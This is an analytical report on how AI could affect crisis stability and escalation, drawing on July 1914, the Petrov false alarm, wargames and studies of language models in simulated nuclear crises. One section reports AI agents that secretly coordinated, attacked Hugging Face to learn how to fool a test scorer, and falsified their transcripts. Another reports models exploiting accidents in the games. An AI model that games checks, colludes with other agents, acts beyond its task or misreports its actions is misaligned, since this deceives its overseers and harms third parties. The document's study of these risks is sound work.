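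Anthropic said that a pause would need a credible way to show that laboratories had slowed. After Anthropic announced some earlier, temporary changes of pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in Fortune (2026). A government could partly meet these demands by setting the length of a pause in advance, applying it to every laboratory and letting foreigners check compliance.

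### Can a promise about future power be believed?

In a February 2026 paper, Patell and Guest propose that the United States use signals of this kind to lower the risk of a preventive attack. The United States would show its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. Patell and Guest call such a use of AI "trampling". Like Mueller, they worry about what a rival believes AI can do, whether or not the belief is true.

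Patell and Guest argue that this would serve the United States' own interest, though some American readers may object that it gives something away to an adversary. They reason that even a war the United States won would be extremely damaging to it. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have sought a better chance of winning.

#### Why spending money doesn't prove restraint

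Costly signals of resolve work because the state that cares more will accept a greater loss to send them. With signals of restraint, the aggressive state has the stronger incentive to send them. Suppose a preventive war would do the United States 6 units of harm, and an aggressive American government would gain 20 by dominating its rivals, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Either government would want to appear restrained to avoid the war, but the aggressive one would also want the chance to gain 20.

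- A restrained government would pay up to 6 to reassure its rivals, because that is what the war would cost it.
- An aggressive government would pay up to 26, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance to gain 20.

An aggressive government would pay any sum that a restrained one would pay to signal restraint. China would therefore learn nothing about American intentions from watching the United States spend money, or from a long and expensive pause in training that left the United States free to do as it liked afterwards.

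A penalty for breaking the promise could work better. If the United States faced a penalty of more than 20 for trampling a rival, even an aggressive government would refrain. China then wouldn't need to find out which kind of government it faced.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and foreign pressure might no longer work, as Delaney also warns. One suggestion is to keep many of America's AI chips in a country outside Washington's control. Americans could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But an American government with powerful AI might be rich enough not to care about losing the chips, or strong enough to take them back.

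#### When governments change

A promise that depends on a government's good intentions is also weak because those intentions can change. Suppose China would lose 6 in a preventive war and 60 if the United States trampled it. China does better by waiting only if the chance of being trampled is below 6 ÷ 60, or 10 per cent. If a restrained American government had a 5 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the chance that it would do so within three years would be just over 14 per cent, which is above that threshold. A large enough penalty would reduce this problem because it would also deter the next president, unless that president valued dominance even more.

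A promise built into the AI itself, as Delaney suggests, could also outlast an election. But users can often get models to break their rules, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply remove some of its safeguards. Patell and Guest expect it to be even harder to make the rule survive in successors that the model helps build.

Congress could make it harder for a president to act alone, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress before any combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week. An attack by AI systems that lasted an afternoon might meet neither condition.

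#### A promise that rivals only half believe

Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then trample China. Multiplied together, these give a 15 per cent chance of China being trampled, which is above the 10 per cent at which attacking becomes worthwhile. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 30 per cent, the total would fall to 9 per cent and China would do better to wait. If China expects to catch up within a few years, it would only need to trust the promise of restraint until then.

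Mazarr's proposal for formal pledges between the two countries relies on a similar effect. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities as they arrive. China could observe this restraint, though an aggressive government could also behave well while it was still vulnerable.

Some reassurances could make matters worse. If Washington announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close. Suppose the announcement lowered China's estimate of the chance of American aggression to 30 per cent, but raised its estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage was possible to 75 per cent, and that the United States would get it first to 60 per cent. Multiplying the three gives 13.5 per cent, still high enough to make an attack worthwhile.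 Patell and Guest recognise this danger but expect the benefits to outweigh it, because rules for new weapons are weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

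## Comparing the speed of decisions and who makes them

A reassuring message can prevent a war only if it arrives before the other side has acted. In July 1914, several such messages arrived too late. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, and within twelve days Europe's five leading powers were at war.

### July 1914

| Date | Armies | Diplomats |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands |
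| 24–25 July | Russia secretly begins preparing to mobilise; France takes its own first steps | Serbia accepts most of the demands, and Austria-Hungary breaks off relations |
| 27 July | German intelligence concludes that Russia's preparations have begun | Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, speaks of building a "golden bridge" for Austria |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | |
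| 29 July | Russia orders mobilisation against Austria-Hungary | Britain offers to win Austria satisfaction through mediation |
| 30 July | At 6 p.m. Russia orders general mobilisation | At 3 a.m. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urges Vienna to negotiate |
| 31 July | At 1 p.m. Germany orders preliminary mobilisation | Britain offers to support any reasonable German proposal |
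| 1–4 August | Germany declares war on Russia and France and invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany | |

To mobilise, an army called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by rail, on a timetable that staff officers had worked out years before. Germany could do this faster than Russia, and its war plan depended on that lead. Most of the German army would go west through Belgium, defeat France and then turn to face the Russians. If Russia got a head start, Germany would have to fight two strong armies at once. The plan also required a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled a vital railway junction, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait, as Russia could.

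German leaders also feared that Russia would soon be too strong to beat. Stephen Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) describes a Russian programme to enlarge the peacetime army by 40 per cent in four years. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said that in two or three years he would not know how to overcome Germany's enemies. Bethmann wondered aloud whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway. A power shift like this can lead to a preventive attack. It also made time matter more in July, because a government that expects to lose a later war is less willing to risk a late start in the current one.

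### Did the timetables cause the war?

In her 1962 bestseller *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman wrote that Europe's leaders tried to back away from war but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Van Evera asks why a few days seemed to matter so much. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, yet most European officers believed that attackers would win quickly. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a mathematical proof. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times as fast, they fire 10,000 more. Foch left out that the defenders would be in trenches and the attackers in the open.

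The political scientist Jack Snyder, whose work Van Evera cites, traced this faith in the offensive to biases in the French, German and Russian general staffs. Offensive plans gave armies prestige and larger budgets, and few civilians knew enough to challenge them.

Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera compares when governments issued orders with when their rivals found out, and estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilising first, or 20 to 48 miles by Joffre's reckoning. He concludes that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive", meaning that states moved early partly to forestall their rivals. If they had known how strong defenders were, they could have let the other side go first.

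The historian Marc Trachtenberg gives leaders more responsibility in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017). He argues that Russia would not have tried to hide its military preparations if it had thought them harmless. On 30 July France advised Russia to say that it was slowing them but to carry on. Trachtenberg also argues that military pressure started the serious negotiations and later cut them short. Bethmann thought the Russians were bluffing, and he pressed Vienna to compromise only after he learned on 29 July that they were mobilising against Austria. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation ended the chance of a settlement, but rejects the idea that a military machine overwhelmed politicians who didn't understand it.

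In the same volume, the political scientist Dale Copeland says the order of the mobilisations distracts from the war's cause, which was that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement it could get. Jarausch (2012) instead calls Bethmann's policy a "calculated risk" in *The illusion of limited war*. Historians have argued about this for a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as "fragile and short-lived". The disagreement matters for automated warfare because each explanation implies a different remedy.

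| Why war came in 1914 | What would help with automated forces |
|---|---|
| Timetables dragged leaders into war | Ways to pause the systems, and leaders who know how they work |
| Leaders wrongly believed that moving first would win | Forces that can survive a first blow, and realistic tests of how well attacks work |
| Leaders knowingly used the danger to put pressure on rivals | Terms of a settlement ready early, since leaders may not want to press pause |
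| Germany preferred war | Making war less attractive; slower machines would only delay it |

There is strong evidence that leaders knew mobilisation was dangerous, but they did not necessarily understand how it worked. Sazonov seems to have believed that Russia could call up its entire army without Germany noticing at once. The morning after the order, the German ambassador brought one of the red posters announcing the call-up to the Russian foreign ministry, astonishing the officials there. A president could likewise know that putting automated forces on alert is risky and still be wrong about what the software will do or how soon a rival will notice. A pause button would help with that kind of mistake, but it would not have helped with Russia's decision to stand by Serbia even if that meant war.

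In *The Outbreak of the First World War*, Levy and Vasquez point out the problem of testing a theory on the case that inspired it. Much of the theory about the dangers of moving first comes from July 1914, so that crisis can't also confirm the theory.

A mistaken lesson can still be useful. Kennedy had read Tuchman's book before the Cuban crisis, and The National Interest's *The Great War* calls the book's account of the timetables mistaken but of considerable value to him in 1962. Her account encouraged him to worry about events slipping out of control, as they did on 27 October. The same lesson would be less useful to a president whose rival had already decided to attack.

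### Petrov's false alarm

Governments had days to respond to a mobilisation in 1914, but the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to respond to a missile warning on 26 September 1983. According to Brookings, the early-warning system showed five American missiles that would land in perhaps 20 minutes. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, because five missiles could do little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would invite retaliation. He reported a malfunction, and the sensors had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

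The formula used earlier for Khrushchev's decision shows how much this judgement could matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the alarm Petrov put the odds of an American attack that night at 1 to 10,000. Suppose he also thought that a real attack had only a 1 per cent chance of looking like five missiles, and that a faulty system would show five missiles on one night in a thousand. The alarm would then raise the odds to 1 to 1,000. Another officer, who expected the Americans to open with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, might put the chance of seeing five missiles in a real attack at 50 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, the alarm would raise the odds to 1 to 20. The two officers could look at the same screen and disagree because they had different ideas about American strategy.

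Petrov relied on an assumption about something the sensors did not measure, that the Americans would not begin an attack with a small strike. A computer could use the same assumption if someone had thought to include it, but it would go badly wrong if the Americans did plan to begin that way.

One success is also weak evidence of how often people get such decisions right. Someone who initially treated every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would expect a rate of 50 per cent, and one success in one attempt would raise that estimate only to 67 per cent. People sometimes do worse than their instruments. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew thought the airliner was diving towards them, although the ship's system correctly showed that it was climbing.

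It is also unclear what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. His superiors would still have had to believe the report and order a launch, and they might have asked the same question about the five missiles.

#### Automating retaliation

Dead Hand, formally named Perimeter, was the Soviet system for passing launch authority to surviving officers if an attack cut off the leadership. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, special rockets would have broadcast the launch order. The American system was less automated because a person had to start it, though it then sent the launch order by itself.

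A system like this could slow a crisis down. If Soviet leaders trusted it to retaliate after Moscow was destroyed, they had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But it also created a new way for a technical failure to contribute to a war. If the system had wrongly detected the destruction of Moscow, it would have given launch authority to officers while the leadership was still alive. Safety would then have depended on those officers, who would have had much less information than Petrov.

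### How AI could shorten a crisis

The advantage of moving first is roughly the length of the lead multiplied by how much an attacker can do per unit of time. AI could shrink the lead from days to minutes without making it less valuable. If software can do in one minute what an army once did in a day, a lead of three minutes is worth as much as a lead of three days was.

Detection can lead someone to demand a decision sooner, though it does not itself reduce the time leaders have. AI also helps some weapons arrive with less warning. AI Frontiers puts the usual time for checking a nuclear alarm and choosing a response at about 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten minutes.

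Staff may also accept a machine's recommendation out of habit, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system either alone or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events that it did not flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, operators of American Patriot missiles trusted their system when it misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results.

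The danger may be greatest when a system is good enough to use but not as good as people think. According to the article, trust in a new technology will start too high, fall too low after some disappointments, and only then come to match how well the technology works. Trust in an early-warning AI could stay too high for a long time. There have been no nuclear attacks since 1945, so its builders would have to train it on simulated ones, and years without an alarm would look like proof of reliability.

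The danger of the "flash war" Brundage fears depends on how strongly each side's systems react. Suppose each side's software answers the other's last move with one that is 20 per cent stronger. After 30 responses, the latest move is about 237 times as strong as the first. Governments have a month to notice if each move takes a day, as it roughly did in July 1914, but only half a minute if each takes a second. If each response is instead 20 per cent weaker than the last move, the responses shrink to almost nothing after 30 moves, and the speed does no harm.

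Fast systems are not always dangerous, but it is hard to predict how two of them will interact. Each side can test its own software against a copy or a guess, but not against the rival's real system, which the rival keeps secret. AI Frontiers predicts that the first true test will come in a live confrontation.

### How AI could lengthen one

AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 12 minutes to work out what they are seeing. If AI cuts that to 2 minutes, the president has 28 minutes to think instead of 18. The same system might also recognise a reflection off clouds that would otherwise be mistaken for a missile. Too little trust in AI can be as harmful as too much, because staff who had stopped trusting it after earlier errors might ignore a correct finding that an alarm was false.

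AI could also make it safer to wait. Uncrewed submarines or aircraft that stay out for months might be harder to destroy than ones that return regularly to base. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident they can retaliate. By the same reasoning, countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. The United States could therefore reduce the risk of a hasty launch by not threatening a rival's deterrent, but its armed forces have strong reasons to use AI to hunt for that rival's submarines.

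July 1914 suggests that better warning is useful only if waiting is safe. German intelligence noticed Russia's secret preparations early, and Trachtenberg thinks this was a main reason German generals pressed for action. At 11.45 a.m. on 31 July, Berlin received reliable confirmation of Russia's general mobilisation, and it ordered its own preliminary measures an hour and a quarter later. Quicker intelligence would probably have brought the German order forward, because the war plan made any delay dangerous. A country with AI early warning and vulnerable missiles could be in the same position.

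### Would an AI have started a war?

Brookings argues that an AI with the power to decide might have started a nuclear war in three Cold War crises: Cuba, Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer. Whether this is convincing depends on the imagined AI's rules and data. Brookings says the AI would have learned from the "ideas, doctrines, and procedures of the day", perhaps through many imaginary scenarios.

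| Crisis | What the imagined AI relies on | What it might do | What could change its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | American doctrine opposed Soviet bases nearby, and no sensor could show that warheads were absent | Order air strikes | Assuming that unseen warheads are ready to fire, so that strikes are more dangerous |
| False alarm, 1983 | Soviet doctrine called for immediate retaliation | Launch | Expecting a real first strike to be large |
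| Able Archer, 1983 | NATO knew it was only holding an exercise, so real Soviet warheads looked like preparation for an attack | Recommend at least a nuclear alert | Allowing for the possibility that Soviet leaders were afraid |

For Able Archer, Brookings predicts only an alert, which is far short of choosing war. In the other two crises, the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. An AI that had learned to follow doctrine would follow it, but so would many people. Most of Kennedy's advisers, for example, favoured air strikes. Brookings compares an AI that follows doctrine with the people who disobeyed or overruled the standard advice, and a typical official of the time might have done no better than the AI.

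Kennedy's caution came partly from seeing combat in the Second World War and watching his own government bungle an invasion of Cuba in 1961. An AI can also learn about such failures. Today's general-purpose models were trained on far more history than any military adviser has read, including accounts of these three crises, so they differ greatly from a machine that has only a rulebook. Rendall and colleagues cite a narrower worry from the strategist Kenneth Payne, which also concerns only one design. He thinks an AI built to assume that states are rational might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that officials avoided.

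Brookings concedes that a very good AI might have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people. Its counterfactual is a strong argument against giving the final decision to a machine that follows doctrine. Researchers need to test real models in simulated crises, including some with deadlines, to find out how other systems would behave.

### Who would actually decide

AI Frontiers doubts that any government would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders usually trust their own judgement, and an elected leader who proposed such a system could expect a public outcry. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order the use of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions.

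Armed forces also have less use for AI with nuclear weapons. These are mainly for large targets that planners chose long ago, whereas AI is most helpful for finding things that move. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped both sides search for each other's weapons.

AI Frontiers instead sees the danger in human choices. AI may make leaders feel less secure as they race, give them false information about a rival, and leave them less time to think. People under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban crisis came up in its first days, and Kennedy had almost a week to reject them before he announced the quarantine.

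This argument is persuasive for the United States and China but less so for nuclear powers in general. Rendall and colleagues treat Dead Hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think such systems could appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Dead Hand apparently left the last step to an officer, so it does not quite contradict AI Frontiers. But it shows that leaders who fear being killed suddenly may give up control of a nuclear launch in advance.

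A leader can also make the final decision and still lose much of the control over it. In July 1914 Germany's politicians decided whether to go to war, but the general staff had decided years earlier that a war with Russia would begin with an attack on Belgium and France. An AI that assesses the threat, ranks the options and estimates casualties could narrow a president's choices in a similar way. The president would be in the loop, as American law recommends, but would see only the options the AI had selected.

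### When agents act without orders

Some of the most dangerous acts in a crisis are ones no leader chose, such as the stray U-2 flight and the near use of a nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59 in 1962. AI agents can now take comparable actions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

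Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They looked for a way to fool its automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly took part.

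Soldiers also break rules out of loyalty to the people around them. But the crew of B-59 included men with different temperaments, one of whom apparently calmed the captain, and one person in the right position on a submarine can stop a launch. Many of the agents were copies of the same models, so they were more likely to make the same mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Its refusal had no visible effect on the other 700 agents.

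The agents left far better records than most soldiers do, including their step-by-step reasoning, but some also learned to falsify those records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained actions that differed from what the agent had appeared to do. The falsifications METR found were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than human investigators. But METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones.

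### How a rival might judge intent

As far as is known, no nuclear power has had to judge an attack like this by a rival's AI, so what follows is an inference from the July incident and older cases. If the agents had broken into a Chinese naval network, hundreds of them dividing up the work and sharing tools over several days would have looked to Beijing like a planned operation, and the true explanation, that they were trying to cheat on a test, would have sounded absurd.

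Beijing would also expect Washington to offer an excuse whether the incident was an accident or a deliberate attack. If Beijing began by thinking the two equally likely, and expected Washington to blame runaway agents after 90 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, hearing that explanation would raise its estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. The July incident makes the explanation easier to believe, which also makes it a better cover story for a deliberate attack. There is also a precedent for lying. On 29 July 1914, Sazonov gave the German ambassador a solemn but false assurance that Russia was taking no steps against Germany.

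The transcripts might persuade Beijing, but the United States or an American company would hold them, and Beijing would know that agents can alter them. Even METR, which OpenAI had invited in, had only six days on the premises, relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove confidential information from its report. METR published the report 44 days after the period it investigated. A Chinese government deciding whether to retaliate would probably have less access and much less time.

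Washington's next actions would be more informative. In September 1931 Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed the Chinese and began seizing the region without their government's approval. The government then kept the territory, so it hardly mattered to China who had given the order. After an AI attack, a government could support its claim of an accident by shutting down the agents at once, helping to repair the damage and giving up whatever they had taken. It is hard to prove that everything has been given up, because a state can return stolen data and keep a copy.

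Some of this would be easier to arrange beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Under it, countries would share information about military systems that use machine learning. OpenAI's agents were not a military system, so an agreement limited to the armed forces would not have covered them.

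## Testing the comparison with wargames and AI simulations

A wargame can put players in the position of a Chinese government that has just discovered an attack by American AI agents, a situation that has not yet happened. The organisers can then run the game again with one thing changed. For example, they could stage a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis twenty times and give the players a hotline in ten of the games.

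It takes many games to learn much this way. Suppose war broke out in six of ten games without a hotline and two of ten with one. Even if the hotline made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17 per cent of the time. A deeper problem is that players' decisions have no real consequences. Players may take risks that would terrify them in office, or give way sooner than a leader who has staked a career on the dispute.

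### Games with human players

The best evidence that acting out a conflict can predict its outcome comes from Green, who used the same eight conflicts on which he and Armstrong tested structured analogies. Students took the parts of the people involved and argued the dispute out, and their decision became the forecast. The 492 participants produced 105 forecasts, 62 per cent of which were correct. Experts relying on their own judgement were right about a third of the time, as were 21 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy, although other experts had expected it to matter whatever the method.

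Role-play probably helps because it is hard to work out alone how two sides will keep reacting to each other. That problem is at least as serious in a nuclear crisis as in a pay dispute. But only one of the eight conflicts was between states, and a student can imagine being an angry nurse more easily than being Khrushchev. The 62 per cent result is a good reason to try role-play on great-power crises, but it doesn't show how accurate the method would be there.

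Who plays also matters. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that he helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An American analyst working alone would probably have recorded the American team's move as restrained.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the first wargames about deterrence with AI, run by RAND, an American research organisation. Players fought a future conflict in which both sides had autonomous systems, and the speed of these systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, which resembles Schelling's idea of leaving something to chance. The game predates today's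 language models, and it was a way of finding possibilities rather than measuring how likely they are. RAND recommended playing more scenarios.

A game meant to measure an effect has to hold everything else constant. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial, which it reported in *Algorithmic Stability*. Players faced a rival great power, and the organisers varied how far that rival had adopted AI. This had no observable effect on strategy. Players in every condition tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The result is some evidence against the idea that a rival's AI will by itself make leaders reckless, although the players were thinking about the AI of 2023.

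RAND has since moved on to AGI. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that each of its "Day After AGI" exercises presents an acute crisis that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Another report titled *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times with people playing the president's most senior security officials. The players most needed to know who or what was behind the crisis. METR took weeks to investigate the OpenAI agents, even with the company's help, so real officials would probably have to act before they had an answer.

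### Language models as players

Busy officials would find it hard to make time for even four runs of a wargame, and four runs provide very little data for statistical analysis. AI models can play hundreds of games cheaply, but these can only stand in for human games if the models behave enough like people.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices overlapped considerably with the experts', but they could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness changed depending on whether the model first wrote out a discussion among the players or simply stated what the team would do. The players in the written discussions barely engaged with one another, and telling the model about their backgrounds and preferences did not produce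 realistic differences between them.

That last weakness would matter a great deal for a crisis like Cuba, where Kennedy overruled most of his advisers. A simulation that gives every adviser much the same opinions may predict the average recommendation well but still get the president's decision wrong. The models in that study are now several generations old, so the experiment is more useful as a method for testing models than as a guide to how current ones would behave.

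Another early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, had no human players. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), the study put one model at a time in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern they could have used to predict when.

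### A tournament of nuclear crises

The most detailed study of this kind so far is *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded discussions among Kennedy's advisers in October 1962.

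A turn worked as follows.

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and whether its rival usually did what it announced.
2. It forecast the rival's next move.
3. It announced a *signal* of what it would do and privately chose an *action*, which could be different.
4. The game revealed both actions at once. Territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, and a lead of five points won the game.

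The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They were given descriptions of these options but not the numbers that ranked them. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make the action one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games.

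Some games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, while others had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The count of games won excludes games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Action matched signal | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 75% | 64% |
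| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 50% | 79% |

Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, which made it believable. Once it turned to nuclear options, it mostly did more than it had announced. It often threatened cities but never chose all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games, which its rivals exploited, but much less restrained in games with a deadline. In one such game, the losing side's government would be overthrown by turn 20. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack, and Gemini treated the threat as a bluff. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. Gemini chose it once, on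 the fourth turn of a game in which each side had been told that the other was about to attack.

No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing from the positions it held. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of actions.

#### Did deadlines cause the change?

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training, which rewards answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, had taught it to avoid escalation, and that the certainty of defeat could override this. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

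The number of games is also small. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's 12 results would still split at least this unevenly about 6 per cent of the time, and so would Claude's. The evidence for the two changes partly overlaps, because three of Claude's four defeats under deadlines were to GPT-5.2.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, players read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, they read that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that they had to consider all options when the alternative was national annihilation. A model might have used nuclear weapons after reading those instructions even with 40 turns left. To isolate the effect of the deadline, somebody would have to run the same scenario with and without it. July 1914 poses the same difficulty, because the timetables and the fear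 of Russia's growth were both present, and historians can't remove one to see the effect of the other.

### How the results compare with past crises

Payne finds support for some theories that scholars developed from past crises, and evidence against others. The game's rules could partly explain both findings.

| Idea from past crises | What the models did | Fit | Feature of the game that may explain it |
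|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders misjudge their rivals | GPT-5.2 repeatedly expected more restraint than it met | Good | Both sides had to move without seeing the other's choice |
| Fear of a power shift encourages early action | Models spoke of acting before it was too late in every game about rising and declining powers | Good | The instructions described a decisive moment |
| Nuclear threats deter | The rival reduced its escalation after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions | Poor | The side that escalated further gained territory |
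| Leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons | At least one side used them in 95 per cent of games | Poor | Threats against cities gained more territory once somebody had used a nuclear weapon |
| Crises can end in a compromise | No model made a concession | Poor | One side's gain was always the other's loss |

These games left no room for the kind of deal that Fearon describes, which helps explain why the models didn't compromise. Battles wore down the armed forces, but territory decided the winner, and no division of it could leave both sides better off. Kennedy could trade missiles in Turkey that he didn't much need for something he valued more, but the models had nothing similar to offer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they would refuse a good deal.

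League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames in general tend to favour action. They ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argue that researchers need to calibrate both the players and the game before they can say where escalation comes from.

The evidence on power shifts needs particular care because fear of decline is central to arguments about preventive attack over AI. In one game, Claude explained its boldness by writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". This explanation repeats Claude's instructions, so it doesn't confirm the theory that fear of decline leads to attack. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested the same idea by changing one fact at a time. He asked GPT-4o mini, an earlier OpenAI model, to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order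 a military intervention, and repeated the question 100 times for each of 640 descriptions.

High domestic support raised the average rating by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10. A closing window of opportunity had a statistically significant effect in only two of the five scenarios. In one of those, a power invaded an island it claimed as its own province. That scenario resembles Taiwan, but it described the window only as "closing soon", with no threat of permanent defeat. The window had a larger effect on more capable models, so the contrast with Payne's games may shrink as models improve. For now, AI simulations provide weak support for the claim that fear of a power shift leads to war.

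Payne also argues that a crisis can get worse when both sides believe each other's threats. When Claude played a copy of itself, each considered the other highly credible, and they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also considered each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Credibility can't explain both results, and the pairs were playing different scenarios.

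The accidents are the part of the games most like October 1962. Like the Soviet leaders who learned of Maultsby's flight, a model could see what its rival had done but not whether the rival had meant to do it. Some models chose to exploit their own accidents. Gemini wrote that its rival now probably overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it would use this impression to keep the territory it had gained. A government whose AI agents attacked another country by mistake could be tempted to do the same. If it expected to gain from looking reckless, it would have less reason to send the explanation that Kelly and others want crisis channels to carry.

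### The same models under different tests

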